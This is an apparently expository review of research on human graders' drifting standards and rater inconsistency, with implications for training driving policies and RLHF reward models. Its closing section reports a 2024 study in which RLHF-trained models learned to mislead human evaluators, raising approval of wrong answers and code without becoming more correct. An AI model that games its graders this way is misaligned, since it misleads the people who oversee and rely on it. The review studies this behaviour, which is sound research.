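Other experiments change how bad the individual items are. The best-known result suggests that people are more likely to accept misconduct when it grows gradually than when it appears all at once. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people photographs of jars of pennies, each with someone's estimate of the value. Participants either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a random check, and they lost $5 if it found the estimate too far out.

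The jars always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates of their contents for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. Both groups then saw identical estimates for six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these inflated estimates, compared with 24% for the group that had seen the jump.

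The gap appeared in all four of the paper's experiments. When people received a fixed payment, and so gained nothing by approving, they accepted 31% of the estimates after a gradual rise and 16% after a jump. When they earned $1 for each correct decision, they accepted 19% and 3%. Taken at face value, these results would be strong evidence that people tolerate rule-bending, because the approvers had been told to check the estimates and, in one experiment, were paid for correct decisions.

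However, Bazerman, one of the two authors, wrote in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data for their joint papers. He reported that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had access to the raw data. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025), a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, which she denies. The penny-jar paper was not one of the four, but the failed replication is reason enough not to rely on it.

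Some newer work supports a narrower version of the idea. Across six experiments, *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) found that repeated cheating can turn into continuous cheating, and that gradual change makes this more likely. But those participants were deciding whether to cheat, while a grader decides whether to approve someone else's behavior, such as a stranger's rolling stop.

Even if the penny-jar result were sound, it would not show that people knowingly tolerate misconduct, because nobody could see how much money was in the jars. When Gino and Bazerman asked people to estimate the amounts themselves, those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. They may have partly believed the inflated figures. A grader watching a clear recording of a car rolling over a line is much less likely to be honestly mistaken.

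### Why the results seem to conflict

Levari and colleagues are often cited for the finding that people become stricter, and Gino and Bazerman for the finding that they become more lenient. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the proposals in the ethics-board experiment were getting better, while the estimates in the penny-jar experiment were getting worse. If people judge each item partly by comparing it with the ones they have just seen, they will become stricter when the material improves and more lenient when it deteriorates. The reversed dot experiment also fits this explanation, and it does not depend on the penny-jar data.

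The findings conflict on whether the speed of change matters. Gino and Bazerman reported that gradual change made people more accepting than sudden change. Levari and colleagues compared a sudden drop in blue dots with a gradual one, in a version with 37 students, and found no detectable difference. But they compared the students' first 200 answers with their last 200, long after both groups had reached the same mix. Students who saw the sudden drop would have had about 400 dots to adjust to it. In Gino and Bazerman's penny-jar experiment, the comparison began in the round when the estimates jumped, and approval in the group that saw the jump rose from 3% to 37% over the next six rounds. If those figures are real, speed might affect how quickly a standard moves without affecting where it ends up.

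Grading can resemble either situation. A team that reviews drives from a steadily improving policy is closer to the ethics board. A team whose clips show rolls at two miles an hour this month, three the next and four the month after would be closer to the penny jars, because each new batch would look normal next to last month's. Comparing new clips with a fixed example of an unacceptable roll might help in both cases, but none of these experiments tested this.

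### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

A standard can also change because somebody rewrites the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code banned anything with at least one of three features. The dog rules, for instance, banned any dog that was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

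For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person said any feature was present. In the verdict condition, other people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

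The factual answers implied more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 37.8% of the individual meal photographs, and for 63% of those on which people in the factual condition disagreed most.

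People giving verdicts were also less likely to tick the features themselves, for 11 of the 12 features across the four codes, so they were not only excusing features they had noticed, such as a dog being large. Context doesn't explain the difference either. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the factual questions were for, such as judging whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, and their answers still differed from the verdicts. In a smaller check, asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference.

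The researchers trained models on each kind of label and tested how well the models predicted people's verdicts on new items. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate than models trained on verdict labels and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20–40% random noise to the labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. On the forum comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on verdict labels improved it by 5.5%. However, results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

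These comparisons treat the verdicts as the correct answers, which gave models trained on verdicts an advantage. A test against the factual labels might well have favoured the other models. The experiment does show that models learn the harsher or more lenient standard in their training labels, so the difference between the two questions persists after training.

A 20-point gap could matter a lot at a stop sign. Take the 70 rolling stops and 30 full stops from the earlier example, and suppose graders accept 95% of the full stops. If they rejected 80% of the rolling stops when asked a factual question, about 33% of the accepted clips would show a rolling stop. If they rejected 60% when asked for a verdict, about 50% would. The graders and the rule would be the same in both cases, but a policy trained on the clips accepted under the verdict question would roll through stop signs noticeably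 more often.

### Which answer should a model learn?

Balagopalan and colleagues say that a system meant to reproduce human judgement should arguably learn from verdicts. Participants who treated close calls as acceptable may have been giving people the benefit of the doubt, and were not obviously making mistakes. Wrongly accusing someone of breaking a rule can hurt that person, whereas misdescribing a skirt is only inaccurate. The researchers leave open whether it is better to establish the facts and then apply the rule, or to reach a judgement and then justify it. They note that juries usually return a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact.

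That argument is weaker for demonstrations. Rejecting a clip punishes nobody, and the driver will probably never hear about it. The company loses one example, while accepting a bad clip may teach a car to endanger other people. If the benefit of the doubt is meant to avoid harm, graders should often give it to the pedestrian. A verdict is still useful when a driver breaks a rule for a good reason, such as the swerve to avoid a child, which a list of facts might record only as crossing a line.

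Recording both what happened and the grader's decision would solve some of the problem. If the record shows that a car crossed the line at three miles an hour and that a grader accepted it, an engineer can later apply a stricter rule without anyone rewatching the clip. Drift also becomes easier to recognise, because if the recorded speeds stay the same but graders accept more clips, the standard has probably moved.

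But asking for the facts and the verdict on one form may not work, since people who gave verdicts also reported fewer of the relevant features. In another small check, Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference in verdicts when people assessed the features first, so reordering the form would probably not help either. It would be safer to have different people record the facts, or to take them from instruments such as speed sensors where possible.

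### Students, crowd workers and trained graders

Professional graders might be steadier than the people in these experiments, but expertise doesn't seem to remove the effects of rarity. In the blood-cell study, medical professionals became more reluctant to report blast cells when the cells were rare and feedback was given, as novices did, though the change was smaller. The skin-lesion study found no evidence that expertise made a difference, but its authors call their measure of expertise crude. Both studies tested whether people could recognise something rare, and neither asked experts to accept or reject a breach they had clearly seen.

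The ethics-board and rule-violation experiments are closer to that decision, but they used students and online workers who had no long manual, no experienced colleague to ask and no record of earlier decisions on similar cases. A company's graders may have all of these, and they can usually replay a clip, while Levari's students saw each dot for half a second. Graders also have employers to please, which could push their standards either way.

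Student samples may also exaggerate how much standards move. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues repeated the colour and ethics tasks and found that older adults shifted less than younger ones in both. In their model, part of the difference comes from older adults' tendency to repeat their previous answer. A grader who did that would look consistent without necessarily applying the rule any better.

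The biggest gap in these experiments is that none followed a standard through months of full-time work. The blood-cell task, for example, took novices about an hour. A shift that appears within an hour could keep growing, level off or disappear overnight. A company could test this by changing the share of rolling stops in its graders' queues for a few weeks and including the same borderline clips before, during and after the change.

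## Records of the same material labelled more than once

Labelling projects often last weeks or months, much longer than a laboratory session, and some keep records that show how the labels changed. Some of these records measure agreement between graders, others measure repeat agreement, and a few measure both. It is harder to establish why the labels changed than it would be in an experiment, because workload, staffing and the written rules often change at the same time.

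### Three graders who moved apart

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three students judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students were native speakers studying African languages. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, and the software recorded the time of every label.

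Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. The researchers used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 1/5, so two graders gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the usual scale, so a reader who saw only that figure would not have suspected a problem. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that agreement also declined across batches in an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets, whose researchers did not investigate the cause.

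The tweets don't seem to have become harder. Agreement was about 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, and it did not depend on how confidently software identified the language as Setswana. But these are crude measures of difficulty that would miss, for example, an increase in irony.

Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Graders were supposed to mark a factual statement about a bad event as neutral and explicitly critical language as negative. Under that rule, a grader could gradually come to require harsher language before calling a tweet negative. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what changed. According to its results section, confusion between negative and neutral grew in the later batches, which would fit a shift in the graders' standard. According to its discussion, that confusion was stable and the change came from a broad increase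 in confusion across all pairs of labels, which sounds more like carelessness.

The graders sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in practice to under nine by the sixth batch, but the largest speedup came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Two of the graders also began giving the same label in longer runs. Their average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign of automatic labelling.

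This is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. If tweets arrive in random order, the expected length of a run is

1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

The final dataset was about 42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, so even a fully attentive grader would average runs of about 1.6 identical labels in a row. A grader who had come to label 55% of tweets neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.8. Longer runs could therefore come from a change in standard, without any loss of attention.

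### What happened within the first minute

The strongest pattern in the Setswana records concerns the time between the first and last grader's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend having all graders complete each batch within a fixed time window.

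But the time between labels also grew as the project went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. Anything else that got worse over the project, such as boredom, could produce a similar table. The fifth batch also coincided with the students' end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the last overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Busy students may have spread their work over more days and also paid less attention to it.

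The table doesn't look much like gradual drift, either. Agreement drops sharply between the first row and the second, then stays flat for up to a day. If the graders' standards had drifted apart slowly, they would hardly differ after a few minutes and would differ more after several hours. It is more likely that agreement is high in the first row because the labels were not independent. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, a grader labels between three and seven tweets a minute, so three people who label the same tweet within a minute must be within a few tweets of one another in the queue. This happened 901 times. The software hid each grader's labels from the others, but students working side by side could have discussed them, and the timestamps can't show whether they did.

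Without those 901 tweets, kappa for the project would be about 0.68, and the drop from 0.80 to 0.65 would still need explaining. The time between labels may be part of the reason. But the last batch scored 0.60, below the average even for tweets that graders labelled more than a day apart. Either gaps of several weeks lower agreement more than gaps of a few days, or something else had got worse by then. The researchers have released their timestamps, so someone could compare tweets completed quickly with those completed slowly within a single batch.

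No grader in this project labelled the same tweet twice. One student's standard may have changed while the other two stayed the same, or all three may have changed in different directions.

### The same people, asked again

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* had 25 people label 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again, over four weeks. The texts were conversations in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and the labels were 20 techniques, such as flattery. The graders' second set of labels matched their first only moderately, with agreement averaging 0.44 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. Agreement was higher for psychologists and communication experts (0.51) than for parents, teachers and teenagers (0.39).

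Most of these changes don't show in the totals. Graders applied 1,821 technique labels in the first round and 1,816 in the last, but on average they kept only about 65% of the original labels for each technique. They kept about 75% of the "flattery" labels and only 41% of the "liking" labels. Some of the changes also had a clear direction, with graders using "liking" 25% less often in the last round and another technique 46% more often.

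*How Annotation Trains Annotators* presents this mainly as learning. Graders became more confident and wrote more detailed descriptions, but their agreement with one another barely rose, from 0.319 to 0.327. The study also gave a language model 30 labelled examples from either the first or the last round. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's answers overlapped with the graders' majority labels on other texts by 0.521 with first-round examples and 0.536 with last-round examples.

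That gain doesn't necessarily mean the later labels were better. The same people produced the test labels in the middle of the project. Between the first and middle rounds, the organisers held a session to answer the graders' questions. The last round may have matched the test better only because both followed the standard that graders adopted after the session. If so, the model learned a slightly different standard depending on which week's labels it saw.

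The study also lacks a comparison with texts that graders saw again after only a day or two. Graders were choosing among 20 overlapping techniques, and many of their choices might have changed even in that time, so it is unclear how much the intervening work contributed to the changes.

Even the person who invented a set of labels can apply them differently later. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode a function in the plot, such as "disruption" or "return". Shvets did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Repeat agreement was 0.47 to 0.73 on where episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on their functions. In two of the myths, Shvets often placed the same function one step earlier or later than before, so the changes were not random.

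One person's readings of three myths are weak evidence about graders in general, and the functions in the scheme were deliberately named but not defined. A written rule about stop signs should be easier to apply consistently. But driving labels also combine events with interpretations. A grader might mark the start of braking at nearly the same moment each time, yet call the driver "cautious" in March and "hesitant" in June.

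### When a new grader joins

Grading standards can also change when one grader replaces another. In the third round of grading in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, a PhD student replaced a professor as one of the three graders. The student found stigma in 66.7% of 150 texts, while the two returning graders found it in 30.0% and 24.7% of the same texts.

If each grader had labelled a separate third of a larger collection at these rates, the project would have recorded stigma in about 40% of texts. If the third grader had labelled at a rate similar to the returning pair's, the figure would have been about 27%. A manager might conclude that online discussion had become much more hostile, even though the increase came only from a change in staff.

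The same round introduced a rule for separating texts that display stigma from texts that only discuss it. The newcomer had to learn the task and the rule together, so some of the difference may come from inexperience. But the rule did not confuse everyone, since the returning graders agreed on 69% of the texts in that round, compared with 68% in the round before. The team discussed and settled every disagreement, which will have limited the newcomer's effect on the final labels. A company with only one grader per clip could not make this check, because it would have no disagreements to find.

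### Hidden repeats and steadier graders

Other projects have found less change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which the researchers suspected AI had made more common in research papers. Two of them judged whether each of 1,000 uses was annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers were recent. To check for drift, the team repeated 40 sentences from early in a grader's queue later in the same batch, under new identifiers, and did this in both batches.

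The two graders gave the same answer as before on 76% and 84% of their 80 repeats, and most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". One grader moved three sentences into the "annoying" category and four out of it, while the other moved two in and none out. The team had shuffled the sentences so that any drift would affect old and new papers about equally. It also kept some older uses, which seldom annoyed anyone, in the second batch, because Levari and colleagues had shown that people's standards can depend on how common a category is.

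Even so, one grader labelled 5.6% of the 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The hidden repeats could not be used to check this increase, because each one was in the same batch as its original. There were also too few of them to show much about a rare label. A grader whose rate doubled from 5% to 10% would mark only about four more of the 80 repeats as annoying.

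The rise may be partly chance, since the two batches contained different sentences and the upward trend across that grader's work was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The other grader's rate stayed at about 11.5% in both batches, then reached 17.9% for 2026 papers in a later session. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that this grader was becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Their results are good evidence that standards stayed steady within a batch, but they do not establish how much a standard moves from one session to the next.

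In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, no repeat rating changed by more than one point out of five, which also suggests that graders can be fairly steady. A one-point change could still matter if a company accepted everything that scored three or more.

These studies are hard to compare with those that found more change. Choosing between "annoying", "legitimate" and "unsure" is much easier than choosing from 20 techniques, and graders may remember some of their earlier answers if they see the same material again soon enough.

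### Separating quality from strictness

Exam boards have a similar problem. A candidate may get a low mark because the essay was poor or because the marker was harsh. Statisticians often handle this with a family of models named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which estimate the quality of the work and the severity of the marker separately. A simple version for driving clips is

log(p / (1 − p)) = q − t

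where p is the probability that the grader accepts the clip, q is the clip's quality, and t is the grader's threshold at the time. The left-hand side is the log-odds of acceptance. A borderline clip, with q at 0, has a 27% chance of acceptance when the threshold is 1. If the threshold falls to −1, the chance rises to 73%.

| Clip | Quality | Accepted when threshold is 1 | Accepted when threshold is −1 |
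|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 | 88% | 98% |
| Slow roll | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Fast roll | −3 | 2% | 12% |

The odds of acceptance rise by the same factor, about 7.4, in every row. But graders already accepted nearly all the full stops, so the acceptance rate rises far more for slow rolls. With 70 slow rolls and 30 full stops in the recordings, the share of rolls among accepted clips rises from 42% to 63%. A grader who becomes more lenient about all clips can therefore change what a model learns about rolling stops. Comparing clips in pairs avoids this problem, because t cancels out.

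A change in staff can shift the threshold for applying a label. On the stigma texts, the newcomer's threshold was about 1.5 to 1.8 points lower on the same scale than those of the returning graders, a difference nearly as large as the two-point shift in the table.

Acceptance rates alone cannot separate q from t, and having several graders judge the same clips does not reveal a shift they all share. In the Setswana project, all three students labelled every tweet, so a researcher could estimate how their thresholds for "negative" moved relative to one another. But no tweet appeared in two batches, so a shift all three shared would look like a change in the tweets.

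### Anchor items

The usual remedy is an anchor item, which graders judge at intervals throughout a project. The item stays the same, so a lasting change in how often graders accept it must come from the graders.

Anchors work best when they are borderline. In the model above, a grader whose threshold fell from 1 to −1 would accept about 37 of 50 borderline clips instead of about 13. With 50 obvious full stops, the same change would raise acceptances only from 44 to 49, which is easy to mistake for luck. Detecting smaller shifts requires many more anchors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point fall in the threshold, which raises acceptance of borderline clips from 27% to 38%, a company would need about 300 independent judgements before the change and another 300 after it. One grader would probably start to recognise the clips, but a team could share them out if the company only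 wanted to measure the team's average.

The anchors also have to include the kind of breach that graders might be starting to tolerate. If graders relax only about rolling stops, anchors about lane changes and following distances will show no drift. The simple model gives each grader one threshold for all rules. A company could instead estimate a separate threshold for each rule, but it would then need enough anchors for each one.

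Once a company has measured a shift, it can correct for it by weighting clips differently in training. In the example, it would weight each accepted slow roll by 0.27/0.73, or 0.37, and each accepted full stop by 0.88/0.98, or 0.90, which would bring the share of rolls back from 63% to 42%. To do this, the company must identify the slow rolls without relying on the graders whose standard has changed. Recorded speeds would be enough for stop signs, but probably not for something like courtesy to other drivers.

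A different kind of correction gives more weight to graders who seem reliable. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes software that scores graders on how well they agree with their own repeat labels and with other graders. On one dataset with low-to-moderate agreement, using these scores to combine labels and train a classifier raised the classifier's macro-F1 score, which weights every category equally, from 0.691 to 0.740. In another project, the researchers replaced a low-scoring grader with an existing high-scoring one, and average agreement rose from 0.396 to 0.465.

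These results suggest that reliability scores help when some graders are careless or unusual. They don't show what happens when most graders drift together, when the scores could make things worse. For example, three graders might agree on all of 100 clips, including 20 rolling stops that they reject. If two of them then start accepting the rolling stops, each relaxed grader agrees with one colleague on 100 clips and with the other on 80, averaging 90%. The grader who kept to the original standard averages only 80%.

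Repeat labels could correct this or make it worse, depending on when the material was first labelled. In the successful classifier test, Cook and colleagues gave equal weight to a grader's agreement with colleagues and with their own earlier labels. If all the repeats are of recent material, every grader matches their own labels perfectly, and a simplified version of that score gives the relaxed graders 95% and the strict one 90%. If the material was first labelled before the change, the relaxed graders match only 80% of their own earlier labels. Their score falls to 85%, so the strict grader, still at 90%, counts for more than either of them.

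## Studies of people who rate chatbot answers

Research papers on chatbots often report how well the graders agreed with one another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, the people who produced the training labels agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

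If each of the two answers wins about half the time, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26, all below the acceptable level of 0.6.

Agreement is no higher in recent studies. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three graders agreed on the better of two replies 57.6% of the time on average, and kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 depending on the pair of graders. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses for how well the assistant supported people's control over their own decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they examined cases where it disagreed with the workers.

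In one check for *PairPref* (2026), two graders agreed on 97.75% of judgements, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77% because they had given nearly everything the same label. When they picked out every acceptable reply to a request, a task closer to filtering demonstrations, they chose exactly the same set in only 62% of 400 situations.

Some of this variation comes from how hard the comparisons are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% on those they had discussed. Two answers from a good chatbot are often hard to rank, so low agreement today doesn't mean that graders have got worse. None of these rates measure repeat agreement, which is needed to tell whether a grader's standard has moved.

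### The same person and nearly the same prompt

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether graders have stable opinions before combining their answers. They start from survey research, citing Philip Converse's 1964 report that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people apparently had no opinion, and answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

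Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two public chatbot datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100.

PRISM had few exact repeats and PluriHarms had none, so the researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They counted two prompts as similar if their embeddings scored at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, on a measure that gives identical texts a score of 1. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, a gap larger than roughly one standard deviation of the usual differences within a grader's scores. In PRISM, 19.9% of the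 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms.

Neither figure is very reliable. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, rated by about 90 to 100 people, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of these four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The average rating rose from 28 for the first prompt to 51 for the second. A grader who scored the second prompt 20 points higher was probably doing the job properly, but still counted towards the 35.7%.

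The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and there 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app got average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of graders scored them more than 30 points apart. The individual swings cancelled out, as random errors should. Two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 79.6 and 64.7. That difference would survive however many people a company hired. (Some graders may have thought the first request really was worse, since it spoke of a rapid increase in reactivity.)

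The PRISM figure is 19.9%, but a robustness check in the same paper, with the same 0.9 and 15-point thresholds, gives a rate of about 55%. The search also matched prompts but not answers. Of 135 pairs with identical prompts and a gap of at least 15 points, only 65 had identical answers too. In the other 70, the gap may reflect differences between the answers rather than inconsistent grading.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One grader scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello", which was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as cases where nobody could plausibly have a real preference. Another 14 involved answers that a reasonable person could see in two ways.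 For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so these cases don't show how often graders give the same answer the same score.

### When less consistent graders are also more lenient

The paper's most important result concerns the direction of the inconsistency. For each grader and each theme in PluriHarms, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

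inconsistency ratio = variance of the grader's ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that grader's ratings chosen at random

The researchers then split the graders at the median for consistency. The less consistent half rated content about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. According to the paper, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts when the less consistent graders were filtered out.

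If inconsistency is correlated with leniency, it does more damage than random noise. Suppose graders prefer a careful answer to a charming one by 55 to 45. Flipping a tenth of the labels at random changes the split to about 54 to 46, so the careful answer is still preferred. But if a tenth of all the labels move from the careful answer to the charming one, the split becomes 45 to 55, and a reward model learns the opposite preference.

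A change of staff could also shift the labels, as it did for the stigma texts. If the less consistent raters went from half of the workforce to 80%, the average harm rating would fall by about four points.

The ratio measures how much a grader's scores vary within a theme, but not whether graders repeat their judgements, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. Scores ought to vary within a theme, because Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request from benign to clearly harmful, then selected a range of them. A grader who gave every self-harm request 90 and every privacy request 30 would have a ratio near 0. One who ignored the theme and judged each request by its severity would have a ratio near 1, and would look inconsistent even if they gave identical scores a year later. That grader would also score the mild requests lower, which might account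 for part of the 13 points. Careless answers might account for some of the rest, since a person who picks scores at random averages about 50 and so seems lenient about anything that others rate at 70.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws five graders for each prompt and takes their majority verdict. Compared with draws from all the graders, draws from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and draws from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but filtering out the less consistent graders would flip only the first 17, or about 11%. Some of those flips may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline requests, on which any two groups of five might disagree. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many, but the paper doesn't report one.

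Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict a grader's ratio from age, education, politics or the other traits they tested, so a company could not easily screen for it when hiring. They also did not train a reward model with and without the less consistent graders, so they leave open whether filtering or weighting those graders would improve the model.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold the choices they make, then trained reward models on unreliable labels. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

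One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page swapped in the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Some of the reasons graders write beside their labels may therefore be invented to fit the label rather than show why they accepted the answer. Not all the explanations were invented, since in some undetected swaps the participant still described the answer they had originally picked.

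Participants could miss a swap even if their first choice wasn't arbitrary, because the page hid the other answer and people online tend to trust what a study tells them. Also, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the trick. A grader who defends a driving clip they had meant to reject would be more worrying, but Wu tested only text.

For the reward models, Wu took Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless data and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a chosen share of pairs. Swapping 10% at random lowered a small model's ranking accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers fell faster, halving when about 16% of pairs were swapped for the small model and 33% for a larger one. A developer who checked only ranking accuracy could easily miss this drop.

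Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners did little harm to the models, while swapping them on the 30% with the narrowest margins almost destroyed what they had learned. Since graders are most likely to waver on close pairs, their errors may do more harm than random swaps do. But the experiment reversed every close pair in that group, and a grader who guessed would get about half of them right.

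### Criteria that change during grading

In these studies, raters changed their answers to a fixed question. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied nine software practitioners who could also change the question. A language model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. The practitioners spent up to 40 minutes choosing criteria for a good list, giving the model's outputs a thumbs up or down, and using a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks that matched their grades.

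Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had begun by rejecting any list with an entry that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke that rule, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. The researchers call these changes in criteria "criteria drift".

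The change from "all" to "most" looks a lot like tolerated rule-bending, because the standard moved towards what the model was already doing. The main difference is that these people wanted to rewrite the rule openly. Paid graders who cannot edit their manual might loosen how they apply it instead. The study didn't test this or count how many grades would have changed under the new criteria.

One participant twice rejected an output that they no longer considered bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Checking for drift with repeated items could fail for this reason, because graders who recognise an old item and copy their old answer will appear consistent even as their judgements of new material drift.

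Some revisions were improvements. While grading, one participant found rules that the original instructions had left out. Another was unsure whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A new version of the model could lead people to revise their criteria again.

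Larger projects revise their criteria as well. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of chatbot answers labelled for safety, replaced its first definition of a harmful answer after the researchers found it too simple. They also discussed graders' questions with the labelling company almost daily. Over two months, agreement in the project's quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The graders had probably learned the researchers' standard, as intended, but a label from the start of such a project may not mean the same as one from the end.

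### Answers that fool the grader

People can also accept more bad outputs without lowering their standards if the outputs become more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count how often people approved something wrong.

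The study compared each model before and after RLHF. Two versions of the reading model learned from different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar question-and-answer arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but people approved a larger share of the outputs.

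| What the model learned from | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

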